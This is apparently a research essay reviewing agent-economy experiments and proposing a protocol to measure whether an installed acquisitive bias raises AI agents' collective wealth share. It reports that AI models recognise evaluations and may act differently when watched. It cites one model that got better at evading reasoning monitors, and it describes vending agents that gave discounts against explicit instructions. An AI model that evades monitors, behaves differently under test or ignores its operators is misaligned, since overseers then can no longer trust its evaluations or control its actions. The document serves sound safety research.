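The volunteers barely noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Experimenters therefore can't rely on complaints to find out whether an agent is taking too much from people.

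### Did aggressive bargaining pay?

Some volunteers asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, while one asked for an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude classified the instructions from the interviews as aggressive or not. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers' asking prices were also about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item, and aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more, which was not significant either.

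The volunteers chose their own instructions, so the experiment doesn't establish that greed is unprofitable. Those who chose aggressive instructions may have differed in other ways, such as owning better things or overvaluing what they owned. A high asking price may also be part of bargaining aggressively, in which case adjusting for it removes some of the effect under study.

The estimates are also imprecise. The published p-value for buyers (0.778) implies a 95% interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more per item. That range includes the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus, so aggression could have mattered as much as the choice of model.

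It is also unclear how much the instructions changed the agents' bargaining. To show that the agents could follow instructions, Anthropic cites one that adopted the style of an exasperated cowboy at a volunteer's request. But a speaking style is easier to verify than hard bargaining. A proper manipulation check would compare opening offers and concessions.

A better version would interview everyone as before, fix the asking prices, and then randomly choose which agents bargain aggressively. Even this would test negotiating style rather than acquisitive bias. Testing the bias would require giving some agents a leaning their owners had not asked for, such as holding out for $25 after the owner had said $20 was enough.

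The market was also too short for small advantages to compound. It lasted a week, and Anthropic then paid out the balances as gift cards. Nobody used the profits from one market to start the next with more capital.

### A public economy of 22 models

AITRAP, a public platform launched in October 2026, has run for longer. Its 22 agents, each running on a different commercial language model, earn credits for extending one another's chains of reasoning. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) analyses the first nine days, when the agents produced about 96,000 contributions.

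The reported Gini coefficient is 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.72. The top four agents' share fell from 97.2% on 19 October to 49.4% on 25 October. These figures measure activity scores, not credits or money. If four of 22 agents hold 97.2% of a total, the Gini must be at least 0.79, so the 0.58 describes the platform after the top share had fallen.

The platform changed its rules twice during those six days. On 19 October it replaced its tax schedule, lowering the top rate from 98% to 75%. Two days later, a single update raised the rewards for several kinds of contribution and changed how some agents chose what to do next. Until then, the code had given those agents a fixed preference for one kind of contribution. Lei and Lei don't attribute the fall in the top share to any one of these changes, because the changes came too close together to separate their effects.

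Observing the platform for longer under stable rules would not reveal why some agents lead, because there is only one history to observe and each model has only one position in it. A leading agent may be more skilful or more acquisitive than the others, or other agents may have happened to build on its early work. Part of its behaviour may also come from the platform's code. The activity score is hard to interpret too, since an agent can score highly because others continue its work. One agent scored 20,141 with 33,952 contributions, while another scored 7,782 with eight.

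Even the published rules were unreliable. The platform announced a tenfold reward for continuing deep chains of reasoning. Lei and Lei reconstructed four conditions for the bonus from the code. Of the 354 contributions that met them, only 36 had received it. Most of the others had failed a further condition, which required another agent to continue the new contribution. An experimenter who trusted the announcement might wrongly conclude that agents that ignored the bonus had little interest in earning.

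Lei Zhenbing, the first author, created the platform. This gave the authors full access to the data but also created a conflict of interest, which the paper discloses. The authors propose introducing future rule changes in stages, so that they can compare agents under a new rule with agents still under the old one. To study acquisitive bias, the operator would also have to run several copies of each model and randomly choose which copies get the bias.

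### Vending machines that gave money away

An earlier example suggests that agents can also take too little. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Language-model agents chose the stock, set prices and took requests from more than 500 people. They sold over $14,000 of goods, but none made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

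The agents accommodated customers too readily, giving discounts even after explicit instructions not to. One sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. During the same promotion, it offered another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. If these agents had a bias that affected their balances, it was towards generosity.

Andon Labs looked for power-seeking and found no more than running a business would justify. Agents tried to expand into new markets and win customers, but none refused maintenance or shutdown. One agent, acting as chief executive, wrote about its "empire" in increasingly grandiose language, but no agent took power-seeking actions to match.

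Real stakes may not explain the contrast with the unpaid refunds in Vending-Bench. The office machines ran on older models, and their customers were people who could argue back. Many were AI professionals who tried to trick the agents, usually several times a day at each site. Andon Labs accepted this as free safety testing but acknowledged that it made the setting less realistic. It said it might move to less hostile places if models became aware of their unusual situation.

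### Agents that suspect a test

Models have since become much more likely to notice such things. In October 2025, Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told its testers so. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

By September 2026, evaluation awareness had become a serious obstacle to interpreting safety tests. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found signs of it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, quotes Apollo's conclusion that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour therefore "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of the company's own alignment results.

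GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reviews the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An experimenter therefore can't assume that an agent believes its market is real just because its reasoning never mentions a test.

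Other models may also recognize tests without saying so. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats stated suspicion as a lower bound on awareness, since models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests in under 1% of cases, but their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware. It also describes an earlier benchmark that tested whether nine leading models could tell tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks, which make up an agent economy. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models also differed between test prompts and real ones.

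It is less clear whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, doing so had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, which could make a real bias look smaller in the laboratory. An economic simulation could also make the bias look larger, since an agent might treat it as a game in which ruthless play harms nobody. However, in the language-model version of Sugarscape, GPT-4o attacked less often when the prompt mentioned a game, though the test was tiny.

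Randomly assigning the bias can make the comparison with unbiased agents fair, but the experiment may still understate what the bias would do in a real shop if agents suspect a test. Suppose biased agents keep 10% of the refunds they owe when they think the customers are real, and 2% when they suspect a test. If they suspect a test in 41% of runs, they will keep 6.7% on average. Installing the bias could also make agents more suspicious, for example through an odd sentence in the prompt, so the experimenter should measure suspicion in both biased and unbiased agents.

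More realistic simulations can reduce evaluation awareness. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 showed much more of it in conventional tests than in real use, while the level in simulated deployments was much closer to that in real use. An agent economy could similarly use customer messages and supplier emails from working businesses, with names removed, instead of model-generated ones.

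### Three meanings of "real stakes"

A market can have real stakes because the money is real, because the agent believes it is real, or because people bear the losses. Any of these can be true without the others. If Andon Labs let an agent spend $500 that the company had already written off, the money would be real but no customer would be worse off. In a convincing simulation, an agent may believe that its customers exist when they don't. People can also lose something other than money, as when one volunteer in Project Deal ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned.

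The three senses of "real" affect the results differently. An agent can respond only to what it knows or suspects, so its conduct depends on whether it believes the market is real. The people in the market respond to losses they notice, perhaps by complaining, haggling harder or buying elsewhere, which limits how much a biased agent can take. Real money that changes neither the agent's beliefs nor anyone's behaviour should not affect the outcome, except through bank rules, fraud checks and similar constraints that a simulation leaves out.

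In Project Deal, Markets A and D both used Opus for every participant, and the owners took no part in the bargaining. Goods actually changed hands in only one of them, but if the agents couldn't tell which market was real, any difference between the two would be due to luck.

### Crossing actual and believed stakes

An experimenter can separate these effects by varying actual stakes and believed stakes independently. The obvious method is to lie to some of the agents, but a lie about real customers is risky, because an agent that thinks it is in a simulation may be careless with their money. It is also unnecessary. The experimenter can give the agents true odds and then draw lots:

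| | Agents learn that 3 in 4 markets are real | Agents learn that 1 in 4 markets is real |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep their gains and losses** | 15 markets | 5 markets |
| **Everyone gets their money back afterwards** | 5 markets | 15 markets |

The experimenter tells the human customers which kind of market they are in, while the agents know only the odds of each kind. Each of the four combinations of actual and believed stakes includes markets with biased agents and markets with placebo agents, in numbers as equal as possible. The experimenter can then estimate Δ, the change in the AI agents' collective share that the bias causes, separately for each combination.

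If Δ is much larger when agents think the market is probably real, ordinary simulations understate the effect of the bias. If this belief doesn't change Δ, experimenters can worry less about realism. If Δ is smaller when customers can lose real money, that would suggest that they defend themselves, which simulated customers might not do.

The method works only if the odds change what agents believe. An agent may dismiss any statement about real money as part of a test, and customers who know they will get their money back may reveal this in their messages. The experimenter therefore needs a manipulation check for belief, such as saving a copy of each agent at the end of a run and asking it to estimate the probability that the customers' losses were real.

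Another option is to grade the agents' reasoning for signs that they suspect a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) provides a scale that counts even a hedged remark such as "this might be a test" as a moderate sign of awareness, but does not necessarily count ordinary uses of the word "test". An agent with a low grade could still suspect a test without saying so. If the odds do not change what the agents believe, a similar Δ in both columns would show nothing about the effect of believed stakes.

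### Cost, consent and loss limits

The full design would be expensive with real people. Trades between the volunteers in Project Deal cancelled out, so paying the participants in its one real market cost $100 for each of 69 people, or $6,900. If the AI share has a standard deviation of 5 points across markets, an experimenter needs about 44 markets per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect. Two arms would take 88 markets, about 6,000 people and $600,000. Testing whether the effect itself differs by 3 points between the two belief conditions would take about 350 markets and $2.4 million. With the 40 markets in the table, an experimenter could detect only large differences.

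A cheaper plan is to start with simulated markets, where the only cost is computing, and test how agents' behavior depends on whether they believe a market involves real people. The experimenter could truthfully tell agents that some markets in the study do, and give different groups different odds that theirs is one of them. The experimenter could then run a few real markets to measure something less variable than the collective share, such as the fraction of owed refunds that agents keep. Trials with cash refunds or vouchers are easier to repeat than trials with goods, because a volunteer can give away a bicycle only once.

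Customers in a real market with biased agents could lose money, so consent is harder to arrange than in Project Deal, where volunteers who unknowingly had weaker agents lost nothing. The experimenter should tell customers beforehand that AI agents will handle their purchases, that some of these agents may treat them unfairly, and the most they could lose. The experimenter can wait until the end to reveal which agents are biased, since customers who knew would avoid them. Suppliers and other outsiders haven't agreed to take part, so the agents should deal only with businesses that have agreed or with simulated ones.

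The software should enforce the maximum loss and track every customer's balance, since Project Deal suggests that people may not notice a bad deal. But a low limit can hide the effect. Suppose 50 customers start with $5,000 in total, and the AI agents they trade with start with the same total. If each customer can lose at most $10, the AI agents' share can't rise above 55%. This leaves room for an effect of 3 percentage points, but not for the compounding that would make a small bias important over hundreds of rounds.

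Requiring human approval for large purchases can prevent serious losses. In Andon Labs' deployment, customers copied an employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each, but nobody placed the order because a person had to confirm it. In an experiment on acquisitive bias, the reviewer should not know which agents are biased, and the software should record what each agent tried to do before the reviewer intervened. Otherwise, a careful reviewer's interventions could hide an agent's bias.

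## A design that could separate the three causes

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that changes only how acquisitive the agents in an economy are and then measures their collective share. The protocol proposed below would do this. Other researchers have tried most of its parts separately. Its numbers should be revised after a pilot.

### The market

One hundred AI agents each run a shop in a simulated town. The outside party consists of 100 scripted accounts: 50 customers, 25 rival sellers, and 25 owners with four AI-run shops each. Both sides start with $10,000, so the AI agents' collective share starts at 50%. The agents must sell at listed prices, refund faulty goods in full, pay their owners half of each round's profit, and reinvest the rest. A skilled agent can get richer within these rules, and any gain from breaking them is excess.

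The scripted customers need a rule for leaving a shop that has cheated them, because customers who never leave would make almost any bias profitable. All payments go through one ledger. Regmi and colleagues checked theirs by recomputing every agent's change in balance from its own transactions, and the figures matched in all 91 runs. Without such a check, a bug that created money on one side could be mistaken for an effect of bias.

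A run lasts 200 rounds. In the growth model, an advantage of only 0.1% a round moves the AI share from 50% to 55% in that time, and an advantage of 1% moves it to 88%. A shift of 5 percentage points is therefore a reasonable target.

### The arms

Every arm except the skill arm uses copies of the same model. The experimenter sets the dose according to how the copies behave in the manipulation check. When the task has a cap, low-dose copies gather 3% more than placebo copies, and medium-dose copies gather 10% more.

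| Arm | The 100 AI agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified (zero dose) | Ordinary copies | None |
| Placebo | Copies with an irrelevant trait | Unmodified |
| Low dose (four arms) | 1, 25, 50 or 100 biased copies, the rest placebo | Placebo |
| Medium dose (four arms) | 1, 25, 50 or 100 biased copies, the rest placebo | Placebo |
| Skill | Copies of a stronger model with nothing installed | Unmodified |

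The design needs at least two doses because Qian's experiment showed sudden jumps. It includes arms with a single biased copy for the test of summing.

The placebo trait could be a preference for formal language, installed by the same method and at the same strength as the bias. In the mixed arms, all the unbiased AI agents also have this trait, so the biased agents differ from them only in which trait the experimenter installed. If the placebo and unmodified arms end with different AI shares, the installation has side effects.

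Regmi and colleagues used another kind of placebo, a second version of their town with a different layout. The Gini coefficient rose by only 0.1%, and they treat the two layouts as equivalent. But agents made 9% more tool calls in the second layout, and their economic actions failed 15.5% less often. Both differences have a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six pairs, so each went the same way in all six. Some of this may be chance, since they tested eight outcomes. Still, a bias experiment needs to count actions as well as measure wealth in its placebo arm.

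### What the skill arm adds

The skill arm measures how much a known difference in ability changes the AI share in this market. Suppose the stronger model earns 20% more than the ordinary one in the skill check and raises the AI share by 8 points. If a medium dose of bias raises the share by 4 points, its effect is about half that of the skill gap.

A stronger model may also be more or less acquisitive, so it must also take the capped task. If the stronger model gathers more excess than the ordinary one, the experimenter can instead use the ordinary model and give it better information. Qian did this with sensors of different accuracy. In a town of shops, the better information could be accurate forecasts of demand.

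The ledger is a second way to tell the causes apart. It divides each AI agent's gain into money from ordinary trade and money from breaking rules, such as by withholding refunds, overcharging or keeping the owner's profit. It should also track what the agent later earns by reinvesting each kind. In the skill arm, the gain should come almost entirely from trade. If most of the gain in a biased arm also comes from trade, the manipulation has probably made the agents more skilful or more active.

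### Giving every arm the same luck

Each seed fixes one world: when customers need something, which deliveries arrive broken, and who starts where. The experimenter runs every arm in every world and compares arms within each one. With *M* worlds, the variance of the average difference between two arms is

(*V*₁ + *V*₀ − 2*C*)/*M*

*V*₁ and *V*₀ are the variances of the AI share in the two arms, and *C* is the covariance between the two shares. Shared luck makes *C* positive because a good world raises the AI share in both arms, and this effect cancels when one share is subtracted from the other.

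Reusing a seed is not enough for this, because most simulations take all their random numbers from a single list, in order. Suppose a biased agent ignores a refund request, so the program skips the random draw for whether the customer accepts the refund. Every later number is then used for the wrong event, and the one that would have made a delivery fail might be used to determine whether it rains. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in epidemic models in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. They gave each kind of decision its own list, which in some applications cut the number of runs they needed by more than a factor of ten.

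*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) goes further and calculates each random number from the seed and the name of the event. The random number that decides whether customer 17's kettle breaks in round 40 is then the same in every arm, whatever has happened before. The paper also describes a simple test, in which the programmer adds a step that uses random numbers but changes nothing, such as a vaccine with zero effect. If the results change, some events are not getting the same random numbers as before. An experimenter should do this test with scripted shopkeepers, because language models vary from run to run anyway.

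Pairing doesn't remove lasting advantages of position, so the biased agents rotate through the shops. In the arms with 25 biased agents, those agents take shops 1–25 in the first world, 26–50 in the second, and so on. After four worlds, each shop has had a biased agent once. The order of moves rotates the same way. In half the worlds, the AI agents as a group should also swap locations with the scripted rival sellers, as far as the numbers allow.

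### Why paired runs drift apart

A language model adds its own randomness when it chooses words, and a small difference in wording can have large consequences. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), agents made 60,000 attempts at coding tasks. Repeated attempts at a task typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one pair, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one copy planned to search for a particular piece of code, while the other planned to look around more widely. The first put its correction in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded. In an economy, a differently worded email could change a supplier's discount, then the shop's prices, and then where its customers go.

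Both of those attempts used the least random output setting, so choosing it doesn't solve the problem. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. This creates tiny rounding differences, which can change the model's choice between two nearly tied words. The company sent one model the same request 1,000 times at the least random setting and received 80 different answers. With software that fixes the order of addition, all 1,000 were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of that software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Experimenters can install it only on hardware they control, but steering requires that access anyway.

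Another partial remedy is to have the biased and placebo copies use the same random draws when they choose their words. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, tried this on standard tests and needed up to 75% fewer samples to compare two models. They expect the largest reduction when the models are very similar, such as fine-tuned versions of one original, and a biased copy and its placebo are similar in this way. But their test questions were independent of one another, so the reduction would probably be smaller in a long market. Restarting the shared draws at the beginning of each agent's turn would at least prevent a difference in message length from misaligning the draws in all later turns.

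The draws must be shared between arms and never between agents in the same run. If all 100 shopkeepers used the same draws, they would tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, which would change how the economy behaves.

Once the bias has changed one decision, the other agents react to a different history, and no technique can keep the two runs aligned. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, most of the remaining noise usually comes from their own sampling, and it recommends averaging several answers to each question. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, but a simulated town can have any number of seeds, so the experimenter should use extra runs to simulate new worlds rather than repeat old ones. New worlds average out the sampling noise equally well and also show whether the effect differs from world to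 world.

### How many runs

Suppose the AI share varies between runs with a standard deviation σ of 10 points, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift δ of 5 points at the 5% significance level. If paired runs have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs is

2σ²(1 − ρ) × (1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Setting ρ to zero gives the number of runs per arm without pairing.

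| Correlation between paired runs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 13 |

The correlation is 0.8 if the shared events account for 80% of the variation between runs and the model's sampling for the rest, and 0.5 if each accounts for half. The benefit of pairing depends on this correlation, which nobody has measured for this market. A pilot can estimate it by running the placebo arm twice in each of 20 worlds. An estimate of 0.8 from that pilot would still be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.92, so the experiment could need anywhere from 6 to 29 pairs. It is therefore safer to plan for a lower correlation than the pilot suggests.

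Kotawala (2026) warns in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that starting from a formula that includes only one arm's variance and then multiplying by 1 − ρ wrongly halves the calculated number of pairs. Here that would give 7 pairs instead of 13, and the experiment would miss a real 5-point shift almost half the time.

The formula also slightly underestimates how many pairs are needed when the sample is small. A *t*-test, which accounts for uncertainty about the standard deviation, needs about 15 pairs. Sixteen worlds would be enough and would fit the rotation of positions exactly.

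Many existing studies use far fewer runs. Each Vending-Bench average, for example, comes from five runs. With five unpaired runs per arm, an experimenter could reliably detect only shifts of about 18 points or more. With six pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.031, compared with about 0.00003 for 16 pairs, so no result from six pairs can remain significant at the 5% level after the standard correction for testing even two outcomes.

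The calculation assumes that results cluster around one value. If the runs split into two groups, as some of Qian's did, the experimenter should compare the proportion of runs in each arm that end above a boundary chosen in advance, such as an AI share of 60%. If 10% of placebo runs and 40% of biased runs end above it, about 30 unpaired runs per arm are enough. Distinguishing 10% from 20% takes about 200 per arm.

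### Changing one market rule at a time

If the bias raises the AI share, the next step is to find out how. The ordinary market allows reinvestment and private messages, has no redistribution, and regularly replaces failed shops with copies of successful ones. Each test changes one of these features in both the placebo and biased arms, then compares the effect of the bias with its effect in the ordinary market.

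| Feature | Change | Explanation under test |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Profits go into a savings account that agents cannot spend on stock | Small excesses grow because agents reinvest them |
| Messages | AI agents can't write to one another | Agents coordinate, or learn bad habits from biased neighbours |
| Copying and removal | Failed shops stay closed and no shop is copied | Biased agents become more numerous |
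| Redistribution | Every account pays 2% of its wealth into a pool each round, and all receive equal parts | The effect depends on wealth staying where it accumulates |

The first change could make a large difference. An agent that wrongly keeps $1 a round and earns 1% a round on it has about $632 after 200 rounds. If it can't reinvest the money, it has $200. That $200 still counts towards the agent's wealth, so this ablation removes only the growth.

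Blocking messages is easiest in a modular testbed. *Shachi*, by Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) at Sakana AI, builds each agent from a language model, a configuration, a memory and a set of tools, and researchers can replace any of these separately. The configuration can be a prompt or a small set of added trained weights, so it could hold either the bias or the placebo. All messages pass through the simulated environment, where an experimenter can record or block them. Customers should still be able to complain, since blocking their messages would also remove refund requests. Agents could still coordinate by watching one another's prices, so an effect that persists when messages are blocked doesn't rule out a cartel.

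The test of copying and removal has to use the arm with 50 biased agents, because copying can't increase the proportion of biased agents in an arm where every agent is already biased. Every ten rounds, the poorest AI-run shop closes, and a copy of the richest shop's agent takes over the closed shop's premises and remaining money. The copy inherits the bias or the placebo trait. If biased agents tend to be richer, their number rises above 50.

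The Diagon market has a similar rule. In *When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), the April version of the Diagon paper, the poorest agent left every six rounds and the richest produced a successor. Removing three agents every three rounds made all the tested measures worse, though in only one run. Liu and colleagues justify relying on a single run by the stability of their three baseline runs, whose average balances were $154, $177 and $167. But those balances differ by up to $23 under identical rules, so a single run is weak evidence about anything but a large effect.

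Under the growth model, a bias that would raise the AI share by 5 points in 200 rounds without redistribution should raise it by only about 1 point with a 2% levy. If most of the rise remains, either the agents have found a way around the levy or the gain does not build up gradually as the model assumes.

Ablations need more worlds than the main comparison because the experimenter is comparing two differences, each with its own noise. Under the same assumptions, about 26 worlds are enough to tell whether a 5-point effect disappears, but it takes about 100 to tell whether the effect falls by half.

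### Testing whether small biases add up

Results from the arms with one biased agent can be used to predict results in the arms with many, most simply by assuming that 100 biased agents take 100 times as much from the outside accounts as one does. However, one agent's effect on the collective share is too small to measure in practice. If 100 biased agents raise the share by 5 points, one agent raises it by roughly 0.05 points, and detecting that would take about 126,000 pairs.

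The experimenter can instead use the ledger to estimate how much money one biased agent moves from the outside accounts to the AI side. The estimate includes unpaid refunds, overcharging, withheld profit and the later returns on this money. Sales the agent loses to outside rivals reduce the estimate, while sales it loses to other AI agents make little difference because the money stays on the AI side. Money it takes from other AI agents doesn't count.

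Suppose a single medium-dose agent moves $12 on average over the run, the economy's total stays at $20,000, and the AI share in the placebo arm ends at 50%. Simple addition then gives the predictions in the second column.

| Biased agents | Predicted AI share | Observed AI share | Observed rise as a fraction of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 51.5% | 51.4% | 0.93 |
| 50 | 53.0% | 52.4% | 0.80 |
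| 100 | 56.0% | 53.0% | 0.50 |

In this example, the effects of the biases add up almost exactly when few agents are biased, but interfere with one another more as biased agents become more common. Perhaps the biased agents compete for the same customers, or the customers start buying from the outside sellers. Multiplying one agent's effect by 100 would have given twice the true figure.

The fraction could also exceed 1. When 25 shops cheat, their customers can go to 75 honest ones, but when all 100 cheat, only the outside sellers are left. If those sellers can't serve everyone, customers have to accept more cheating, and each biased agent takes more than it could alone. Messages could have the same effect by helping the biased agents agree on higher prices.

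Sixteen worlds would not be enough to show that the fraction in the bottom row is below 1. The observed rise of 3 points has a standard error of about 1.6. If one agent's $12 varies with a standard deviation of $8 between runs, the predicted rise of 6 points has a standard error of 1. The 3-point gap between the two rises would then be about 1.6 times its standard error. About 50 worlds would give an 80% chance of detecting this gap.

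### Cost

Qian paid $136.53 for 43,074 calls to Claude Opus 4.8, or about 0.32 cents per call. At that rate, a run with 100 AI agents each making one call per round for 200 rounds would cost $64, and 13 pairs of runs would cost about $1,700. The scripted accounts cost almost nothing.

| Stage | Runs | Cost at Qian's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: the placebo arm twice in 20 worlds | 40 | $2,600 |
| All 11 arms in 16 worlds | 176 | $11,300 |
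| 34 more worlds for the test of summing (placebo, one and 100 medium-dose agents) | 102 | $6,500 |
| Four market changes in 26 worlds, and ten more ordinary runs with 50 biased agents | 218 | $14,000 |
| Total | 536 | about $34,000 |

Qian's calls used about 390 input tokens and 50 output tokens. A shopkeeper with a memory, a stock list and a pile of customer emails would need many more. Regmi and colleagues' agents used about 8,800 tokens per decision. Even if every token were billed at Qian's input price, a decision of that length would cost 4.4 cents, 13 pairs about $23,000, and the whole programme about $470,000. The stronger model in the skill arm may cost more, although discounts for repeated input could reduce the bill.

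Reusing stored results can save some of this money. In Diagon, the program saved the work an agent produced for each combination of job, model and skills, and reused it when that combination came up again. Agents still made every bidding and payment decision afresh. A shop economy could also reuse routine work such as product descriptions, but decisions about refunds, prices and payments to owners would always need a new model call.

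Long prompts can also reduce the number of runs a team can complete. Regmi and colleagues planned 30 seeds for each main condition but completed nine, partly because they chose to make the runs longer. Qian dealt with the same risk by ordering the runs so that stopping early would still leave a publishable result. In this design, the placebo arm and the arm with 100 medium-dose agents should run first, followed by the unmodified and skill arms. The arms with 25 and 50 biased agents can run last, since their effects are probably smaller and harder to detect.

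### What to fix in advance

With 11 arms, two doses and several measures of wealth, some comparison will probably look significant by chance. The pre-registration should therefore name one main result, the difference in AI share after round 200 between the placebo arm and the arm with 100 medium-dose agents. It should also state the range of effects too small to matter, the boundary to use if the outcomes split, and the reasons for excluding a run.

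Exclusion rules are easy to bend after seeing the data. Regmi and colleagues had decided to discard any run with an abnormally low number of tourists, and the cut-off came to 56.5. They followed their rule and excluded a run with 56 tourists, although it was normal in every other respect. In a bias experiment, the rule must not depend on anything the bias can change. For example, excluding runs in which many shops go bankrupt could remove the runs in which the bias did the most damage.

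Qian's experience suggests rehearsing the whole analysis on simulated data before freezing it. While building the software, Qian discovered that one of the predictions could not come true under the experiment's own scoring method, and corrected the method before the runs began. Another mistake, found too late, left one test without a valid result because the test needed a noise estimate from runs that met certain conditions, and none did. A rehearsal with scripted agents, some with a known bias and some without, would probably reveal both kinds of mistake.

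Software faults will still occur during the real runs. Qian repeated only the parts that failed checks set in advance and kept the results that passed. Rerunning a valid part because its result looks disappointing would be another way to choose the outcome.

### Reading the results

Several of these results could occur together.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The AI share rises with the dose, the placebo arm matches the unmodified arm, and the ledger traces the gain to broken rules | The acquisitive bias caused the rise |
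| The placebo arm differs from the unmodified arm by as much as the biased arms do | The installation method changed something else, such as how active the agents are |
| The share rises in the biased arms, but the gain comes from ordinary trade | The manipulation probably increased skill or effort |
| The share rises in the skill arm, and the biased arms stay within a narrow margin of the placebo | Skill matters in this market, and a bias of this size hardly does |
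| The arms differ by no more than repeated placebo runs in the same worlds | Luck is enough to explain the differences |
| The Gini coefficient rises but the AI share doesn't | Biased agents gained mainly from other AI agents |
| The AI share rises while total wealth falls | AI agents hold a larger part of a smaller economy, and may be poorer than without the bias |
| The AI share falls below that of the placebo arm | The bias costs the AI side more than it brings in, perhaps because customers leave |
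| 100 biased agents gain less than 100 times what one gains | Biased agents get in one another's way, so tests of single agents overstate the collective effect |
| 100 biased agents gain more than 100 times what one gains | Biased agents reinforce one another, and tests of single agents understate the collective effect |
| The effect disappears without copying and removal | The bias matters mainly because the market multiplies the agents that have it |
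| Most biased runs match the placebo, but a few end with a much higher AI share | The bias occasionally has a large effect, so its average is a poor guide to the risk |
| The confidence interval includes both 0 and 5 points | The experiment was too small to decide |
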